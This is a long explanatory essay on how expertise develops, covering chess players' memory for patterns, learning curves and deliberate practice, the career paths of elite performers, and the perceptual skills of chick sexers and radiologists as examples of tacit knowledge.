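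In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch developed this into a theory of long-term working memory. They argued that experts learn to store information in long-term memory so quickly, and retrieve it so reliably, that it extends their working memory. In their theory, a strong chess player has a retrieval structure with a place for each of the 64 squares. Ericsson and a colleague had studied a player who memorized a 40-move game without seeing a board. When they named a square, he took about two seconds to say what was on it, and he was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

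Gobet objects that a mental board with 64 places should work for any arrangement of pieces. Yet masters recall few pieces from random boards after five seconds, and only about 17 out of 26 after a minute. They would also have to store a piece every sixth of a second to fill the board in the usual task, whereas S.F. needed a second for each digit. Gobet accepts that a looser version of the theory, in which experts store whole patterns in the structure, would fit most of the results, but most of the explanation would then come from the patterns. Gobet helped develop template theory, so he isn't a neutral judge, though the results for random boards are hard to dismiss.

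The two theories now overlap a good deal. A template is a kind of retrieval structure, because it has places ready for new information. S.F. built his retrieval structure on purpose, while a chess player's templates form as a by-product of study and play.

### Recognition or search

None of this shows that chunks make anyone good at chess. Chase and Simon thought chunks did, because a familiar pattern can bring a move to mind. In some positions from the French Defence, an opening for Black, a master will see at once that White's bishop can take the pawn on h7. The master then checks a few such moves instead of every legal one. Holding attributed masters' skill mostly to general knowledge, to looking ahead more and better, and to judging the resulting positions more accurately. He thought they had little need to recognize chunks.

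De Groot's finding that masters searched no further than weaker players counts against Holding's view, and so does a study of one player over time. Charness retested a man known as DH after nine years in which his rating had risen from about 1,600 to over 2,400, from ordinary club player to master. DH considered fewer first moves and chose more quickly, but he did not look further ahead. He also recalled positions in fewer, larger chunks. The study covers only one player, though, and a search of the same size can still be better if it starts from better moves. Chase and Simon's theory also needs search, because players have to check the moves that recognition brings to mind.

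Stronger players do tend to have larger chunks. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who couldn't say correctly how a knight or a pawn moves. Instead of using the two-second rule, they counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together on two separate attempts. The players had larger chunks than the non-players, and among the players the size of the largest chunk rose with rating. None of the players was a master, though, and better recall could just as well be a result of playing strength as a cause.

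A large memory for patterns may be necessary for strong play, but training experiments show that it is not enough. In 1990 Ericsson and a colleague trained a novice until she could recall real positions as well as a master, and Gobet and Jackson's students improved at recall without ever learning the rules. Evidently a person can have the chunks and be unable to play. The novices lacked everything that a master connects to a pattern, such as the moves and plans that suit it and the dangers it contains.

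Researchers also disagree about how abstract a master's patterns are. Alexandre Linhares and Paulo Brum found that strong players could group positions by their strategic meaning even when the pieces stood on different squares. Merim Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players had done so because the instructions told them to. Charness has suggested that skilled players have several ways of representing a position and use whichever the task requires. That seems the most likely answer, because the mirror-image results rule out purely abstract chunks but not abstract knowledge.

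### What an outsider can learn

A master's chunks are easy to understand once written down. Of the 77 chunks that Chase and Simon recorded from their master, more than three-quarters were lines of pawns, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, all of which a child could learn to spot in an afternoon. Many of the larger patterns also have names. Gobet and Simon expect a master to have a template for the Panov-Botvinnik Attack, for example, and handbooks on openings describe thousands of variations that could become templates.

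A name helps most when the listener already knows the pattern. In one experiment, a short description of a position improved players' recall more when they heard it before seeing the board than when they heard it afterwards. According to template theory, a description heard first calls up a template, so the player can spend the five seconds of viewing filling in its slots. The name "Panov-Botvinnik Attack" wouldn't help someone who has never studied the opening, because they have no template for it to call up.

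Players are not very good at pointing out their own chunks either. Gobet and Clarkson asked players to circle the pieces that belonged together. Only about a third of the chunks the players had shown when copying positions matched a group they circled. On real positions, the chunks averaged almost ten pieces and the circled groups fewer than four. Earlier studies had found a better match, and some of these players may have been bored, since they had 28 boards to mark at the end of a long experiment. De Groot had reached a similar view by listening to players think aloud. He believed masters could put part of their knowledge into words, but not the experience they use to decide how to proceed.

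Chess masters pass on much of this experience, mostly by going through games and positions with their students. Single patterns take little time to learn. CHREST could form 50,000 chunks in about 111 hours, at eight seconds each. But a person has to meet the patterns in actual positions, build large ones out of smaller ones and learn what each is good for. Gobet and Simon guess that a template takes hours to learn and that masters have several thousand of them, so templates alone would take thousands of hours.

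A player can therefore learn a chunk, and can usually describe it once someone has picked it out. But no master could list the whole collection of 50,000 patterns or say which of them made a move look right. A student can learn to see the board as a master does, but only by building up a similar collection of her own.

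## What decades of practice add, and whether expertise levels off

Almost everyone who puts thousands of hours into a skill improves quickly at first and slowly later. If people slow down because human learning has a ceiling, a similar learner with more time would reach the same ceiling. But people may slow down because they don't live long enough to keep improving, or because nobody tells them what they are doing wrong. In that case, the same kind of learning could go further than it has in anyone so far.

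### The shape of a practice curve

In 1981 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gathered results from tasks as different as reading upside-down text and playing solitaire. They proposed that one rule fitted them all, the power law of practice:

T = aN^(-b)

Here T is the time a person needs for the task, N is the number of times they have done it, a is the time they took on the first attempt, and b measures how steeply they improve. If b is 0.4, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 24 per cent, because 2^(-0.4) is about 0.76. A hundredfold increase cuts it to about 16 per cent of what it was. The learner therefore never stops improving but has to practise far more for each gain.

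The main alternative is an exponential curve, T = A + Be^(-cN). A is a floor that the learner approaches but never gets below, B sets how far above the floor they start, and c sets how fast they close the gap. Each attempt removes the same fraction of whatever gap is left. Here are two invented learners who both take 100 seconds at first. The exponential learner has a floor of 15 seconds and loses about 5 per cent of the remaining gap at each attempt:

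| Attempt | Power-law learner (seconds) | Exponential learner (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 69 |
| 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 200 | 12 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 15 |

The two learners take the same time on the hundredth attempt. Over the next hundred attempts, the first gets almost four seconds faster and the second barely half a second faster.

Much of the early support for the power law came from averages over many people, and averaging can produce a power curve from learners who don't follow one. Suppose two people each start 80 seconds slower than their best possible time. One halves that gap every 10 attempts and the other every 100, so both improve exponentially. Their average gap halves after 26 attempts, then takes another 74 to halve again and about 100 more to halve a third time. The average slows down because the quick learner has finished and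 only the slow one still has much to gain, even though each person's gap keeps halving at the same rate. In a large group with many different speeds, the average can keep slowing for a long time. If the speeds follow a gamma distribution, the average gap is exactly a power curve with a shifted starting point.

The psychologists Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort checked this in 2000 with 7,910 learning records from 475 people. The exponential curve fitted better in every unaveraged data set. Anderson (1999) mentions the further problem that most attempts to fit a power curve had left out the floor. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2023) pointed out that both curves assume people improve fastest at the beginning, though some clearly don't. They tested versions that allow a slow start and, for most kinds of task, favoured a delayed exponential,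 in which the learner takes a while to get going.

These experiments mostly measured how quickly people performed a simple task. Nobody can respond instantly, so a limit on speed is little evidence of a ceiling on how many concepts a physicist could learn. The curves also rest on the assumption that a learner keeps doing roughly the same thing, only faster.

### Plateaus, dips and leaps

In the 1890s the American psychologist William Lowe Bryan and the former telegraph operator Noble Harter followed students learning to receive Morse code. The students improved for some months, stalled for weeks, and then improved again. Bryan and Harter thought that the students first learned to recognize letters, and got about as fast as anyone can by listening letter by letter. Meanwhile, the students were slowly learning to hear whole words, but didn't yet know enough of them to get faster. Bryan and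 Harter thought the stall ended when listening for words became faster than listening for letters. Researchers who study chess players would say the students were building larger chunks.

In 1958 the American psychologist Fred Keller disputed the finding, calling it a "phantom plateau" because later studies of people learning Morse code had not found the same stall. Perhaps these stalls depend on how people are taught. A course that introduced common words early might let students move from letters to words without a visible stall.

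A stall alone can't show that someone has reached a limit. A plateau is a stall that ends, while an asymptote is a level that the learner approaches but never passes. On a graph, the two look the same until the plateau ends. Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt, in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017), suggest looking for dips as well. Someone who types with two fingers may have reached the top speed for that method. If she switches to touch typing, she will be slower for some weeks and may then become much faster than before. A dip followed by a leap is therefore a sign that a person has found a new method. Gray and Lindstedt found such sequences in two classic studies of individual learners, and looked for them in a third with a statistical technique that detects sudden changes.

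Destefano and Gray studied nine people playing Space Fortress, a difficult video game that psychologists use to study complex skills. Their average score rose smoothly, but no single player's progress matched it. So averaging can hide the moments when people discover something, as well as distort the shape of the learning curve.

Some slumps have other causes. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) examined one person's slumps and breakthroughs over a long period of practice at a simple assembly task, and traced one slump to a workspace layout that no longer suited the worker's improved skill. People also do worse when they are tired or bored, and a researcher who looks for a new method behind every dip will surely find some that aren't there.

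For concepts, sudden leaps in skill matter more than gradual improvement. A telegraph operator who starts to hear words instead of letters has something new to think with, while one who only gets faster at letters does not. No practice curve can predict when such a leap will happen, because the curve describes progress with a method the learner already has.

### How much practice explains

How someone practises may matter as much as how long they practise. In a handbook chapter, Ericsson (2006) separated the effects of mere experience from those of deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance. In the strict form of deliberate practice, a teacher identifies a weakness, sets an exercise for it and corrects the result. Most drivers, who don't practise this way, learn to drive acceptably in perhaps 50 hours. The skill then becomes automatic, and they can drive for decades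 without getting noticeably better.

The idea comes from a 1993 study of violinists in Berlin by Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. They asked three groups at a music academy to estimate how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18, the best violinists had practised about 7,400 hours on average, good ones about 5,300 and future music teachers about 3,400. The best group averaged more than 10,000 hours by age 20, and other writers turned this into a rule that 10,000 hours makes anyone an expert. Harwell and Southwick, who defend Ericsson's approach, list this rule as a misconception about it. The number was only an average for one group of young violinists, who were still far from the end of their careers.

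In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled results from more than 11,000 people to see how much of the difference in performance went with deliberate practice. Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) gives the overall answer as about 12 per cent. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, lists the results by field:

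| Field | Share of differences in performance explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

A correction in 2018 changed these figures slightly. Some of the unexplained difference comes from poor measurement, since hardly anyone remembers exactly how much they practised as a child. When Hambrick and others allowed for these errors in chess and music, the share explained by practice rose to about a third.

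The figure of 26 per cent for chess means that if you predict players' results from their hours of practice, your squared errors will be 26 per cent smaller than if you guess the average for everybody. It does not mean that practice supplies a quarter of a player's skill. If all players had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, though none of them could have played well without it. So the meta-analysis counts against the claim that practice accounts for nearly all the differences between people, but it doesn't measure how much one person would gain from another ten years of practice.

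Ericsson (2016) objected to a later meta-analysis of sports by the same group, which used the same procedure. He complained that 9 of its 52 estimates were not pure measures of practice, and that it left out two studies of individual training led by a coach. Those studies found correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 between training and level of performance, which would explain more than three-quarters of the differences in performance. But both correlations come from comparing athletes in separate groups, which can inflate a correlation. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) argued in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* that Ericsson's definition of deliberate practice had shifted over the years, which made the theory hard to test.

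Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study in 2019, with interviewers who did not know which group each player belonged to. The least accomplished group had again practised much less, about 6,000 hours by the age of 20, but the best and the good violinists had both practised for about 11,000. Practice explained about a quarter of the differences between players, and counting only teacher-designed practice explained no more. This is some evidence against Ericsson's strict definition, at least among students who all have teachers.

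Individual chess players also differ widely in how much they have practiced. Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that some masters had done little more than 3,000 hours and others more than 23,000. Whatever limits chess players, they don't all reach that limit after the same amount of practice.

### The people at the very top

Studies of students may be a poor guide to how world-class performers developed. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults at the international level of science, music, sport and chess. World-class athletes had practised their own sport less than national-class athletes of the same age and had practised other sports more, typically two over nine years. They had also improved more slowly when young. The early papers of Nobel laureates in physics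 and chemistry were less influential than those of nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those who reached fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14.

According to the review, junior and adult stars are also nearly 90 per cent different people. The difference is less dramatic than it sounds, because the percentage is of everyone who was in either group. About 18 per cent of international juniors reached the same level as adults, and 28 per cent of international adults had been international juniors, which gives an overlap of roughly 12 or 13 per cent. Even if half of each group had belonged to the other, this method would count them as 67 per cent different. Güllich and colleagues also report that international juniors were 49 times as likely as everyone else in their sport to become international adults,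 so being good early is hardly a disadvantage.

Critics think the apparent disadvantage of early success among top performers comes from how the samples were selected. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance can be positively correlated in the population yet appear negatively correlated among the elite. For example, a federation might fund only players whose junior and adult scores, each out of 10, add up to at least 16. A funded player who scored 6 as a junior must have scored 10 as an adult, while one who scored 10 as a junior may have scored only 6 as an adult. Anyone who studied only funded players would conclude that early success was harmful. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports similar patterns in simulations and in data on chess players and athletes tracked over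 time.

Güllich and colleagues had considered two other statistical explanations, that elite performers differ too little to compare and that extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. They argued that neither would reverse the direction of an effect. That doesn't answer Nivard's argument that selection can reverse it. But his argument applies less easily to the chess players, because a place in the world's top ten depends only on adult results. In simple statistical models, that kind of cut-off weakens a positive relationship without reversing it. A reversal is still possible if a few people make enormous late gains unrelated to how they started. The chess comparison also involves only 24 players, so its result could be due to chance.

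The evidence does not yet show that playing several sports helps people, though it may well, perhaps because they find the one that suits them or learn how to learn, as the review suggests. The evidence does make it unwise to predict someone's final level from how fast they improve at 14, as coaches do when they treat an early stall as a sign of the limit.

### Age and experience

Chess also has the best records of how experts fare later in life. In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared the moves of world champions and their opponents with those of a chess program, which let them judge games from 1890 and 2014 by the same standard. They used more than 24,000 games, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit our cognitive peak* (2020). Players improved sharply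 until their early twenties and more slowly until about 35, and began to decline after 45.

Players born later were also better than earlier generations had been at the same age. Nautilus' *Scientists analyzed 24000 chess matches to understand cognition* compares this with the rise in intelligence test scores over the twentieth century. But Strittmatter and colleagues think greater experience could explain it, since young players can now train on computers and play far more games.

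If each generation is better than the last, comparing players of different ages in a single year can be misleading, because the older players will look worse even if none has declined. LMU's *Better than our predecessors* makes the same criticism of ordinary intelligence tests, which people usually take once. The chess records largely avoid this problem because they follow the same people for decades.

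Most research on doctors does not find that those with more experience know more or give better care. In 2005 Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 comparisons of doctors' experience with their knowledge or the quality of their care. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Only two found any advantage for experience that did not later reverse. This is worrying, but most of the studies compared older doctors with younger ones at one point in time, rather than following the same doctors as they aged. Many also tested whether doctors followed current guidelines, which recent graduates have just been taught. An older doctor could be as good as she was at 30 and still do worse on such a test because medicine has changed. The review offers little evidence that older doctors had forgotten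 what they knew, and it hardly covers the skills that experience might improve most, such as noticing that a patient seems ill despite normal test results.

Studies that follow people over time can make ageing look gentler than it is, because those who decline tend to stop competing. *Modelling Athletic Ageing Relative to an Estimated Performance Envelope* (2026) tries to address this by comparing each athlete with the best performance that seems attainable at a given age, instead of with the average. But most athletes have only a few recorded seasons. For sprint speed, the method cannot identify when a particular athlete's ageing began, though it provides some information about how fast it progressed.

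### Why people stop improving

People might level off for at least five reasons, and each makes a different prediction about what would get them going again:

| Cause | What should restart improvement |
|---|---|
| Ageing | Better health, but not more practice |
| Lack of feedback | Quick and accurate news of mistakes |
| Lack of time | More hours |
| A ceiling in the task | A task with more room to improve |
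| A ceiling in the learner | Nothing, as long as the learner stays the same |

A ceiling set by the task is the easiest kind to recognize. The British psychologist Edward Crossman described factory workers who kept getting faster at making cigars for years, through millions of cigars, until they were nearly as fast as their machine allowed. In chess, by contrast, computers play far better than any human, so a grandmaster still has plenty to learn.

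Learners can seem to have reached a ceiling when they have only run short of time to practise. A power-law learner with b = 0.4 who practises for 1,000 hours a year doubles her total practice in the second year, which cuts the time she needs for the task by 24 per cent. The next doublings take two, four, eight and sixteen years, so the last 16 years of a 32-year career bring the same percentage gain as the second year. An observer would say she had levelled off in middle age, though she was still following the same curve. This limit on time may not apply to a machine that can practise day and night and doesn't age.

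The effect of feedback is harder to isolate, since people who get more of it usually also practise more and have better teachers. The best test is to give established experts a new source of feedback and see whether they improve. Something close to this happened in Go, where professionals began to play better after they saw stronger moves from the program AlphaGo. Doctors who never learn what happened to their patients may similarly be able to improve if they get that feedback.

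Ageing clearly contributes to chess players' decline after 45, but the records can't show how much. Players in their fifties may calculate more slowly, or they may study less because they have families and other work. Players also improved only slowly between 20 and 35, before most of the decline, so something besides old age must already have been slowing their improvement.

The remaining possible explanation is a limit in the learner. Limited working memory is a reasonable candidate, and some people practise for a very long time without becoming chess masters. But later generations of players, with much the same brains, reached a higher level than earlier ones. So training was at least part of what held the earlier players back, and their level at 35 was not the limit of what a human brain could learn about chess. Later players also slowed down, at a higher level, and we can't tell from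 the records whether they were near a limit of their own. To find out, someone would have to practise for a century or more in good health, with a teacher who always knew more than they did.

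## Perceptual skill that experts cannot put into words

Chick sexers are a favourite example of experts who can't explain what they know. They sort newly hatched chicks into males and females for egg producers, who don't want to feed males, which never lay eggs. A rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching, and for centuries nobody could reliably tell the sex of day-old chicks. Japanese specialists found a way in the late 1920s and demonstrated it in Canada in 1934, the year schools for sexers opened in Washington and California.

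### What the sexers were looking at

A chick sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and gently opens the vent under its tail. The evidence of the chick's sex is a bump called the bead, about the size of a pinhead, which the sexer looks at for roughly half a second under a bright lamp. The 1985 Los Angeles Times report *It Isn’t Over Easy* describes three sexers who sexed 39,000 chicks in most of a day.

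Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional chick sexers about how they had learned. Trainees sorted live birds and an expert checked the results, but none remembered seeing a simple diagram. They estimated that it had taken them about 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4 per cent. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each chick sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 97 per cent of the time would have lost money. Much of the later learning involved rare types of bead. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than a thousand.

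Irving Biederman, who studied perception, had puzzled over a published set of 18 photographs on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference between the sexes. He and Maggie Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

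To test the rule, they asked 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks to sort the photographs by sex. Half the photographs showed males, and the novices got 60.5 per cent right. Half of the novices then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where the bead was and what shape to look for, and on a second attempt they scored 84 per cent. The other half got no instructions and did not improve. The five professionals averaged 72 per cent on the same pictures. After instruction, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

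A minute of reading can't replace years of practice, though. The photographs came from a survey of types, so they included many rare and difficult ones. A sexer with a live chick can also vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that if each type had appeared as often as it does in a hatchery, the professionals would have scored 84 per cent and the instructed novices 90, both far below what professionals achieve at work. The novices had also learned nothing about handling the birds. But the experiment shows that a large part of what sexers see can be put into words.

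The sexers' knowledge could be put into words, but mostly hadn't been. Some of them already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is most of the rule. They left out where to look, probably because it was obvious to them, and their training worked well enough that nobody needed a better description. When an expert says "I just see it", the knowledge may be impossible to put into words, or it may be that nobody has done so yet. We can't tell which until someone tries to write the description.

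How sexers judge the rarest beads may be harder to put into words, because the usual contrast in shape isn't visible and sexers seem to match these beads to types they remember. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested an album of pictures for these. The album wouldn't put the skill into words, but it could save a learner years of waiting for unusual chicks to turn up.

### An ordinary ability in an unusual place

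Chick sexers interest philosophers because they seem to have knowledge without reasons. A sexer who judges that a chick is male is nearly always right, but may be unable to say why. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) mentions that the American philosopher Robert Brandom discusses the case. Horsey argues that there is nothing psychologically unusual about it, because everyone recognizes chairs and tigers quickly and accurately without knowing how.

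Horsey also doubts that experts recognize a whole object without using its parts, even if it feels that way to them. Fluent readers feel that they recognize whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked people whether the next word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes, evidently because they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing. Birdwatchers, too, recognize distant birds by an overall look that they call "jizz". Horsey describes a wading bird of a common species whose missing tail gave it a jizz nobody knew, and a crowd gathered to see it.

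On this account, chick sexing is hard to learn because nothing draws a beginner's attention to the bead. People seem to be born with a tendency to look at the parts of a face that matter, but they have no such tendency with a chicken's vent. Once training has directed their attention, they can learn to tell the sexes apart through ordinary unconscious learning. This fits the one-minute experiment well. It doesn't weaken the philosophers' argument much, since anyone who needs an example of reliable judgement without reasons can use tigers instead. But it does mean that a skill can be closed to introspection and still be close to common sense.

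### Half a second with a mammogram

A researcher who studies radiologists told WBUR (2016) that they often say something similar: "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." Psychologists call such an impression the gist of an image, which a person gets in a fraction of a second, before searching its details. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. The radiologists noticed more than 70 per cent of the abnormalities, according to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, an article from 2022.

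The psychologist Karla Evans has led much of the later work, which uses mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). *The Gist of the Abnormal* (Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues, 2013) reports that radiologists could tell normal mammograms from abnormal ones at better than chance after seeing them for a quarter of a second, while people without the training could not. Yet when the radiologists had to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast, they did no better than guessing.

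In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) ran four further experiments with 49 specialists to find out what the radiologists were picking up. The radiologists saw each image for half a second, then rated how likely the woman was to have an abnormality and, in most of the experiments, clicked on its most likely position. The researchers left out obvious cancers because spotting a bright white dot in half a second would not be surprising.

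Counting the cancers that a radiologist catches isn't enough to measure this ability, because one who flagged every image would catch them all. Researchers therefore use a measure called d-prime, written d′. It combines the hit rate H, which is the share of abnormal images that the reader flags, with the false-alarm rate F, the share of normal images that the reader flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the curve's area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a reader flags 69 per cent of the abnormal images and 31 per cent of the normal ones. Then z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, so d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A reader who flags images more readily might flag 84 per cent of the abnormal ones and half of the normal ones. Her d′ is also 1, because she is no better than the first reader at telling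 them apart. Someone who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0.

The radiologists' d′ for whole images was about 1, which is remarkable for a half-second look but useless for screening by itself. About three in every thousand women screened have breast cancer. At the first reader's rates, a radiologist who relied on a glimpse would catch two of those three and call back about 309 healthy women.

### Ruling out the obvious explanations

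Evans and colleagues tested whether the radiologists were relying on differences between a woman's left and right breasts, which usually look roughly alike, by pairing breasts from different women. Performance fell but stayed above chance, and it was also above chance when the radiologists saw only one breast. They could also tell normal images from images of a healthy-looking breast in a woman who had cancer in the other breast, though less well than when the image included the cancer.

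Breast density was another candidate, because dense tissue is associated with a higher risk of cancer. But other radiologists' ratings of density were almost unrelated to the first impressions. Evans and colleagues accept that a larger experiment might find some connection.

Radiologists also viewed filtered images. They did much worse with only the coarse pattern of light and dark, but about as well as usual with only the fine detail. So the useful information seems to be in the texture of the tissue.

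In the last experiment, the radiologists saw small patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. They still achieved a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40 on patches with no visible cancer that came from a woman who had cancer, whichever breast the patches were from. If eight patches each supplied independent evidence, combining them would multiply d′ by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, to between 0.9 and 1.1, which is about what the radiologists achieved with whole images. A faint signal spread through all the tissue would therefore be enough to explain their performance, although neighbouring patches are unlikely to be fully independent.

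### Before anyone can see a cancer

If the signal doesn't come from a tumour, it might appear before the tumour does. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 specialists 200 images of single breasts for half a second each. Forty of the images came from women who had no visible sign of cancer at the time but were diagnosed two years later. Another 40 came from women who remained free of cancer.

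Brennan and colleagues measured the chance that a reader would score a randomly chosen image from the cancer group higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median reader reached 0.81 for visible cancers, about 0.65 for the healthy-looking breast opposite a cancer, and about the same for earlier images in which radiologists had overlooked visible signs. For images taken two years before diagnosis that showed no visible signs, the median reader reached only 0.555.

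Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on these earliest images, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because they all saw the same pictures. If the 40 images from future patients happened to look slightly worse for an unrelated reason, most readers would have scored above 0.5. Brennan and colleagues showed that the effect did not come from one or two odd images, but that can't rule out a slight difference across the whole set. They also reported that readers who did well on one group of images tended to do well on the others. Some of that correlation would have appeared anyway, because the same 40 normal images served as the comparison each time.

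Later studies have mostly supported the effect but made it look less useful. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) again found that radiologists beat chance by a small margin, with no consistent improvement when they had unlimited viewing time instead of half a second. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists gave their first impressions on two occasions. Each radiologist's two sets of impressions agreed only poorly to moderately, and agreement between radiologists was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One radiologist's first impression of one image is therefore weak evidence, even if the average of many impressions contains some real information.

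### Statistics of a whole image

Evans and colleagues explain the results with two routes through the visual system. One recognizes the objects a person attends to, but only one or a few at a time. The other takes in the whole scene at once and extracts summary statistics, such as the average size of the objects or the average slant of the lines. It can tell a forest from a city street, but it can't identify a particular object.

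A breast specialist in these experiments had typically read more than 7,000 cases in the previous year. With that much exposure, a specialist could gradually learn, without trying to, how fine textures are distributed in healthy tissue, and then notice when a new image departs from the pattern. Brennan and colleagues found support for this in the fact that first impressions did not depend on the tumour's size or its distance from the centre of the screen. If radiologists were just glimpsing tumours by luck, they should have done better with large and central ones. But the proposal is not yet specific about which statistics the radiologists use, and many could fit the same results.

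The theory also helps explain the failure to locate anything. Brennan and colleagues note that you can guess from a glance at a kitchen where the toaster is. You can also guess from a glance at a shelf of textbooks that it holds no romance novels, but that glance doesn't direct your eyes anywhere. Texture in a mammogram seems to work like the bookshelf. When there is something to see, radiologists do get a rough place to start searching, though they still have to examine it. In one of Kundel's studies, their eyes had landed on two-thirds of the cancers within the first second.

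Experts can also miss something large. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, a 2013 paper by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small lumps called nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of such mistakes, they had spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and an eye tracker showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

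The gorilla was dark, while the radiologists were searching for bright nodules. They were also scrolling through hundreds of images instead of judging one at a glance, so this is a poor test of gist. Laypeople also miss unexpected objects when they are busy with a task, and expertise evidently doesn't prevent this. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, covers experiments in which the problem also arose with unexpected objects that were medically important, such as a large mass in the breast.

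### Teaching the signal and finding it by computer

No one has managed to write a one-minute instruction sheet for detecting gist. Researchers have tried to isolate the signal by changing the images. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, removed different amounts of coarse detail and showed the results to 34 radiologists. Two of the four filters improved their performance on images taken years before a cancer became visible. This would be a cheap way to help radiologists if the result replicates. However, the mildest and second-strongest filters helped, while the one between them made overall performance worse. A real effect ought to change more smoothly with filter strength, so chance may have played a part.

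Another approach is to use a computer to find the statistics. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) used measurements of whole mammograms to predict how abnormal each image would look to radiologists at first sight. If this works, part of the skill can be written as a formula, even though the radiologists have never seen it. They may still be computing something different, because two properties of an image can rise and fall together. Predicting what radiologists already respond to is also a more modest achievement than building an AI that detects things in X-rays that they can't see.

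Beginners can pick up a gist without a formula. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023) reports that 20 people with no medical training could tell normal from abnormal images of tissue under a microscope after a short course of practice. They saw each test image for half a second and beat chance both at detecting an abnormality and at identifying its type. Their results also suggested that several separate signals contribute to gist. Tissue under a microscope may be easier to learn than a mammogram, and beating chance falls far short of expertise. But the experiment makes it unlikely that gist requires decades of hospital experience or a rare talent.

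### Knowing more than one can tell

Psychologists and philosophers call skills like these "tacit knowledge". The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who started from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can pick out a familiar face from a million others without being able to say how. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) takes this to mean that people can tell what they know but not how they know it. A sexer can say that a chick is male, but not how they know.

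By that standard the sexers and the radiologists have tacit knowledge, but so does everyone else. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, argues that it is found in all the usual divisions of knowledge. Polanyi's account is therefore better at showing how common tacit knowledge is than at identifying which knowledge would be hard to share. *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a draft reference article, points out that the term's meaning depends on what counts as telling. A sexer who holds up a chick and says "they look like this" has told an apprentice something, but the words would not help an apprentice who couldn't see the chick.

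The British sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in his 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realize what a learner is missing. Somatic knowledge depends on how the body and brain work. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but nobody can learn to ride by following the equations. Collective knowledge, such as how close to stand to a stranger, belongs to a society, and Collins thought people could acquire it only by living among those who have it.

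The shape of the bead was relational knowledge, since people could learn it from a printed sheet in a minute. A sexer's grip on the chick is somatic knowledge. Recognising the gist of a mammogram seems to be somatic too, because a radiologist with half a second to look could no more use a formula for texture than a cyclist could use the equations, so she has to train her eyes on examples. Deciding how much suspicion justifies calling a woman back may be partly collective, as it depends on what a screening service and its patients expect. An outsider can acquire all of this knowledge by practising on enough cases or joining the profession.

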